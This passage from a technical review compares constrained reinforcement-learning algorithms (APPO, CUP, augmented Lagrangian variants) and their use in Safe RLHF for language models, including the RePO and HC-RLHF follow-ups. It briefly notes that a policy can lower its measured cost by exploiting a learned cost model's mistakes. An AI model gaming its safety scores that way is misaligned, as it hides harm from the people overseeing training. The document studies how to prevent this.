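Dai and colleagues did not test APPO against CUP, although Ji and Long Yang worked on both. The results in the two papers cannot be compared directly either, because they report very different scores for the same algorithm, FOCOPS. On Humanoid, FOCOPS scored 542.5 in the CUP paper at a limit of 20, and 4,925.9 in the APPO paper at a limit of 20.14. Longer training could explain the higher score, but on Ant FOCOPS scored lower in the APPO paper (1,058.2) than in the CUP paper (1,662.5). The two studies probably differed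 in something more basic, such as the reward function, the episode length or the version of the simulated robot.

The CSPO study by Belouadah and colleagues compared APPO and CUP directly by running both in the same software. APPO achieved a return of 2,961 at a cost of 24.5 on Ant, and a return of 9.01 at a cost of 25.2 on PointButton. It beat CUP on return and cost in both tasks, though PPO-Lagrangian achieved a slightly higher return than APPO.

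The rerun also supports the claim that the penalty steadies cost. On at least eight of the nine tasks, the confidence interval for cost was narrower for APPO than for PPO-Lagrangian, for example ±0.5 against ±4.7 on PointButton. APPO's return was higher on Hopper, Swimmer and PointGoal but lower on five other tasks.

### The penalty as a proportional controller

Control theory explains why the penalty has this effect. The ordinary multiplier is an integral controller, as Zhang and colleagues point out in the January 2026 paper that Ji co-wrote. APPO's effective multiplier is ν plus σ times the current violation, so the penalty acts like the proportional term of a PID controller, which responds to the present error.

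The four rounds used earlier to illustrate the multiplier's lag, with a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.02 for ν, also show the effect. The last column adds a penalty with σ = 0.05 and keeps the costs the same for comparison.

| Round | Measured cost | Price in PPO-Lagrangian | Price with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

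The penalty acts from the first round, and the price is already falling by the third.

This depends on giving ν its own step size, which the printed update rule does not do. If σ is also the step size, the weight on the constraint in each round is the running total of violations, including the current one. PPO-Lagrangian achieves the same by updating ν before the policy instead of after it. The experiments evidently used a separate step size, since Dai and colleagues list the multiplier's learning rate as a setting and state that APPO with σ = 0 becomes PDO. Under the printed rule, σ = 0 would freeze the multiplier.

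Zhang and colleagues go beyond a proportional term by using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates unexplained drift in the cost and adjusts the multiplier to offset it. Their method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and gradually falls to the limit. On a navigation task with a racing car, PPO with ADRC was over the limit for 47 per cent of training, compared with 72 per cent for the PID method and 81 per cent for the ordinary multiplier, with an uncertainty of about 20 percentage points either way. In an ablation on the same task, removing the moving target raised the figure from 33 to 65 per cent, so a large part of the benefit came from starting with a looser target.

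### Newer augmented Lagrangian methods

Using σ for both purposes creates a further problem, because each time the algorithm raises σ to strengthen the penalty, it also makes the multiplier change more in response to the next measurement. At σ = 5, a batch whose cost happens to be 5 too high adds 25 to ν, and the policy may then be overcautious for many rounds. Several papers from 2026 change this part of the design.

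The simplest remedy is to cap the penalty factor, σ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, keep APPO's rule for raising σ but multiply it by only 1.01 each time and stop at 5. Without a cap, even that rate would increase σ about 145-fold over 500 triggered updates. Their method, ALaM, addresses a harder problem than APPO does, because it has a constraint at every state and uses a neural network to output a multiplier for each. They also adapted APPO to soft actor-critic, another learning algorithm, and found that it only partly reduced oscillation and often lowered return.

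*PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fixes the penalty factor and updates the multiplier once per round. It presents the absence of slack variables as another difference from APPO, but APPO's algorithm has none either, because the derivation eliminates them. The two do differ when the cost is below the limit, where PPO-EAL weights it by the full ν and APPO by less. A variant of PPO-EAL also adds to ν a multiple of the latest change in cost, which the paper calls momentum. Summed over rounds, these changes equal the current cost minus the initial cost, so the momentum acts as a proportional term.

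Ding and colleagues retested APPO on four simulated robots, with limits on how often each could break a physical constraint. On a cart balancing a pole, APPO broke the speed constraint 2.6 per cent of the time, above the 1 per cent limit and more often than unconstrained PPO, at 1.3 per cent. APPO met the limits with a double pendulum and a robot arm but exceeded two of three on a four-legged robot. Their own method, PPO-EAL with momentum, met all the limits. However, the four-legged comparison used a single random seed, and when they tried five, their method clearly met every limit with only two of the seeds.

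They also found that a penalty factor 50 or 100 times the default led to violations, which they attribute partly to amplified estimation noise. A rule that only raises σ risks the same problem. In gear-assembly tests on a physical robot, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80 per cent of 20 trials and unconstrained PPO in 30 per cent. They did not report a hardware test of APPO.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing convergence proof. The usual guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to a random mixture of all the policies from training, but practitioners deploy the last one. Lu and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within ε of the best return and of satisfying the limits if the algorithm solves each augmented problem accurately enough before it changes the multiplier. The number of gradient evaluations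 grows as 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes up to 64 times as many evaluations.

The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and simple policies built on fixed features, but not neural networks. Lu and colleagues used neural networks when they compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian on three speed-limited robots, with five seeds. The version based on PPO earned slightly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on all three: 3,043 against 3,224 on Ant, 2,934 against 3,010 on HalfCheetah, and 1,644 against 1,675 on Hopper. Its average cost on Ant was 2.4 above the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 5 below.

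## From robot control to language models: Safe RLHF

In the months when CUP and APPO appeared, Ji and Dai were also building shared tools for safe reinforcement learning. In October 2022 their group released OmniSafe, the software library that Belouadah and colleagues later used to rerun both algorithms. The group released the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark in January 2023 and the code for Safe RLHF, which trains a language model under a limit on harm, in May 2023. The Safe RLHF paper followed in October 2023, and the ICLR conference accepted it in January 2024.

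Ji and Juntao Dai (listed as Josef Dai on some of the papers) are authors of all five projects. Yaodong Yang is an author of all but APPO. Xuehai Pan and Ruiyang Sun, who contributed equally with Dai and Ji to Safe RLHF, had worked on both tools. Long Yang, the first author of CUP, is not an author of the tools or Safe RLHF.

Ji, Dai and Yaodong Yang do not seem to have explained publicly why they moved from control to language models. The closest to an explanation is a launch article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *国内首个可复现的RLHF基准,北大团队开源 PKU-Beaver(2)* (2023), which says that safe reinforcement learning is closely related to the safety of language models and that the team already had experience with constrained methods. It cites OmniSafe and MACPO, the team's constrained algorithm for several agents at once, but neither CUP nor APPO. The link from those two algorithms to Safe RLHF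 is therefore inferred from the shared authors, the common constrained formulation and the PKU-Alignment GitHub account, which hosts both the tools and the Safe RLHF code.

### Scoring help and harm separately

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a single ranking. People compare two replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and PPO trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. A single ranking is a problem for prompts such as a request for help in becoming a serial killer. A detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so each annotator has to decide privately how to weigh helpfulness against harm.

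Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected the two judgements separately in *Safe RLHF*. Annotators first labelled each reply safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech and financial crime, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked pairs of replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.00 per cent on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety, compared with 61.65 per cent when they gave one overall ranking.

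The reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. If annotators preferred reply w to reply l, training raises the model's probability for that choice, S(R(w) − R(l)), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores and would stay the same if 10 were added to every score, so this training doesn't set a score at which a reply becomes acceptable.

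A cost limit needs such a point. The cost model C therefore learns from the safety labels as well as the rankings. With w now the more harmful reply, training minimises

−log S(C(w) − C(l)) − log S(s_w C(w)) − log S(s_l C(l)),

where s is +1 for a reply labelled harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The last two terms push harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below it. A cost of +2 thus corresponds to a probability of about 0.88 that the reply is harmful, and a cost of −2 to about 0.12.

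Training on the safety labels greatly improved accuracy. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the harmlessness rankings alone, it predicted the safety labels with 55.4 per cent accuracy, little better than chance. The first cost model, which was also trained on the labels, reached 95.62 per cent. Accuracy fell to about 85 per cent in the next two rounds of training, after researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.

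### A language model as a constrained decision problem

With both models in place, the problem has the same form as the robot's. The table sets the two side by side.

| Element | Simulated robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy π | Network that controls the joints | The language model itself |
| State | Positions and speeds | The prompt and the reply so far |
| Action | A movement of the joints | The next token (a word or part of one) |
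| Episode | One run of the task | One complete reply |
| Reward | Paid at every step, for example for speed | R's score, paid after the last token |
| Cost | Zero or more at every step | C's score after the last token, positive or negative |
| Limit b | 25 per episode in Safety Gym | 0 in the first round, −3 in the next two |

Dai and colleagues began with a stricter aim, a cost of at most zero for every reply to every prompt. They judged this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and relaxed it to an average:

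maximise the average of R subject to the average of C ≤ b.

Their paper requires the average of C plus a constant d to be at most zero, so b = −d. In the conference slides for *Safe RLHF* (2024), they describe d as a way to overshoot the constraint. At b = −3, the average reply has to lie well inside the safe region instead of on its edge.

### The optimizer is PPO-Lagrangian

Safe RLHF trains the policy on the clipped PPO surrogates for reward and cost, which it combines as

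(reward surrogate − ν × cost surrogate) / (1 + ν).

This is the PPO-Lagrangian objective divided by 1 + ν. The division keeps the updates from growing with the multiplier and leaves the balance between reward and cost unchanged. The update also includes a supervised loss on example replies, which helps preserve the model's existing abilities.

Safe RLHF's objective has no quadratic term in the violation, unlike APPO's, and Safe RLHF does not correct the policy for cost in a second pass, as CUP does. Its KL penalty also serves a different purpose from CUP's. CUP's correction step stays close to the temporary policy from the same round, whereas Safe RLHF, like ordinary RLHF, penalises distance from a frozen copy of the model made before the round began.

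The multiplier rule differs in form from the one in the robot papers:

ln ν ← ln ν + αν(J^c − b),

where α is the step size and J^c is a moving average of recent costs. This is a gradient step on the logarithm of ν, which keeps ν positive without a floor at zero. It also makes the response depend strongly on where ν starts. Suppose α is 0.04, the value in the second and third rounds, and the average cost is 5 above the limit. The ordinary rule would add 0.2 to ν whatever its value. The logarithmic rule raises ν from 1 to 1.22, but from 0.1 only to 0.102, and from 5 to 13.6. If a long safe period has let ν drift down to 0.1, it needs about 45 such updates to return to 1, where the ordinary rule needs five. The lag of the Lagrangian method is still there, and at low ν it is worse.

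The cost term printed in the Safe RLHF paper takes the smaller of ratio × A^c and clip(ratio) × A^c, which is right for a quantity to maximise but wrong for a cost. In an implementation that follows the paper, with its clipping margin of 0.1, the cost term becomes constant once a costly token has become more than 10 per cent likelier, so it stops pushing the token's probability back down. APPO correctly takes the larger of the two. Combining the reward and cost advantages into A − νA^c before clipping also solves the problem.

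The other detail is the strength of the KL penalty, which differs between the preprint of *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) and the conference version. The preprint applies half of the penalty to the reward and half to the cost, while the conference version applies the full amount to each. After the division by 1 + ν, the total weight is β/2 in the preprint and β in the conference version, although both list the same coefficient, β = 0.1.

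Dai and colleagues say they wanted an adaptive multiplier because training with a fixed weight may optimize one objective at the expense of the other. They do not explain why they chose the plain Lagrangian method over their own refinements of it. The paper's appendix lists APPO among the safe reinforcement learning techniques they were considering for future use with language models, but the paper does not cite CUP.

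### Three rounds of training

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and produced three successive models named Beaver. In each round, the group collected replies from the current model, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke unsafe replies from the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded to the next round. Annotation cost about $70,000 and computing equipment about $120,000.

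Annotators marked 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's replies to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent for the third Beaver model. Dai and colleagues also computed Elo scores, which rate models by how often they win paired comparisons. When people judged the comparisons, the third model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268.

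The large fall in harmful replies reflects the whole procedure, including two rounds of new adversarial prompts, so it cannot be credited to the optimizer alone. The group also built the evaluation set itself, partly from a tenth of the prompts found in each round of attacks, so some of the test prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts.

Dai and colleagues also tested fixed weights in place of the multiplier, training models on R minus a constant times C, with seven constants from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but Safe RLHF beat them on both measures. This supports adapting the weight during training. The experiment included no other constrained algorithm, so it doesn't show whether a steadier rule, such as APPO's, would have done better still.

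Every part of the result also depends on the learned cost model. A policy can lower its measured cost by exploiting the model's mistakes, so Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from each run and kept one that had trained enough without overfitting to the two scores. They chose checkpoints for the baselines in the same way.

### When safe replies pay for harmful ones

In robot control, a limit on average cost allows some dangerous episodes if enough others are safe. The problem is worse in Safe RLHF because costs can be negative. A robot's safest episode has a cost of zero, but a very harmless reply has a negative cost, which cancels out some or all of the cost of a harmful reply when the two are averaged.

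Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one reply has a cost of −10 and another a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the policy satisfies a limit of zero even though half of its replies are harmful. Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(0, C), so safe replies no longer offset harmful ones. In each batch, safe replies train the model only for helpfulness, while unsafe replies also incur the cost penalty. The multiplier grows with the average of max(0, C), up to a cap, and never falls.

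They compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two language models. The first two columns of results come from the learned reward and cost models, and the last from GPT-4.

| Model and method | Average cost | Replies with cost at or below 0 | Replies GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
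| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

When Llama was trained with Safe RLHF, its average cost was almost 7 below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its replies had a cost above zero, meaning they were harmful. RePO reduced that share by more than half, and its average reward was higher than Safe RLHF's on both models.

The cost-model figures are somewhat biased towards RePO, because Peng and colleagues scored replies with the same public cost model they had used in training. With GPT-4 as a more independent judge, the gap was even larger, at more than 20 percentage points on both models. For Alpaca-7B, however, the baseline was a model the Safe RLHF group had already released, so the two methods were not trained under identical conditions. RePO was also designed to guarantee safety in every reply, but 4 to 9 per cent of its replies still had a positive cost.

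RePO's multiplier becomes a fixed penalty weight once it reaches the cap. Fixing the weight from the start would remove the lag and one source of instability, but the user would have to choose a large enough weight in advance, as with P3O.

Safe RLHF also estimates the average cost from a sample without measuring how uncertain that estimate is. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this with HC-RLHF, which sets some prompts aside before training for a final test. It trains on the rest under a pessimistic constraint, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay below the limit. It then measures the trained model's costs on the reserved prompts and computes an upper confidence bound for the average. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model.

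The chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is then at most δ, which the user chooses. For example, with 4,000 reserved prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, a model passes if its measured average cost is only about 0.1 below the limit.

In 30 trials with a small Qwen model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Chittepu and colleagues also trained Llama3.2-3B once at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. One run per limit is too few to estimate a failure rate, but it shows that Safe RLHF can finish training above its limit.

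The guarantee still concerns the average, so it permits safety compensation, in which very safe responses to some prompts offset unsafe responses to others. It also depends on the cost model being right and on users sending prompts like those in the test. An attacker who looks for unusual prompts breaks the second condition.

Neither successor uses CUP's projection or APPO's quadratic term. HC-RLHF keeps a Lagrangian multiplier but replaces PPO with a simpler policy-gradient method that needs no network to forecast rewards. Peng and colleagues consider projection, citing PCPO, but reject it because finding the nearest policy that is safe for every reply would mean searching an enormous space of possible texts. That argument applies to a constraint on each reply, so it does not rule out CUP's practical version, which takes gradient steps on sampled data to reduce an average cost.

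### Images and robots

In 2025, Ji's group extended the constrained formulation beyond text. Safe RLHF-V applies it to models that take both images and text, again with separate reward and cost models and a Lagrangian multiplier. SafeVLA returns to robot control, using as its policy a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. It treats safe behaviour as a CMDP, the kind of problem that CUP and APPO addressed with much smaller networks.
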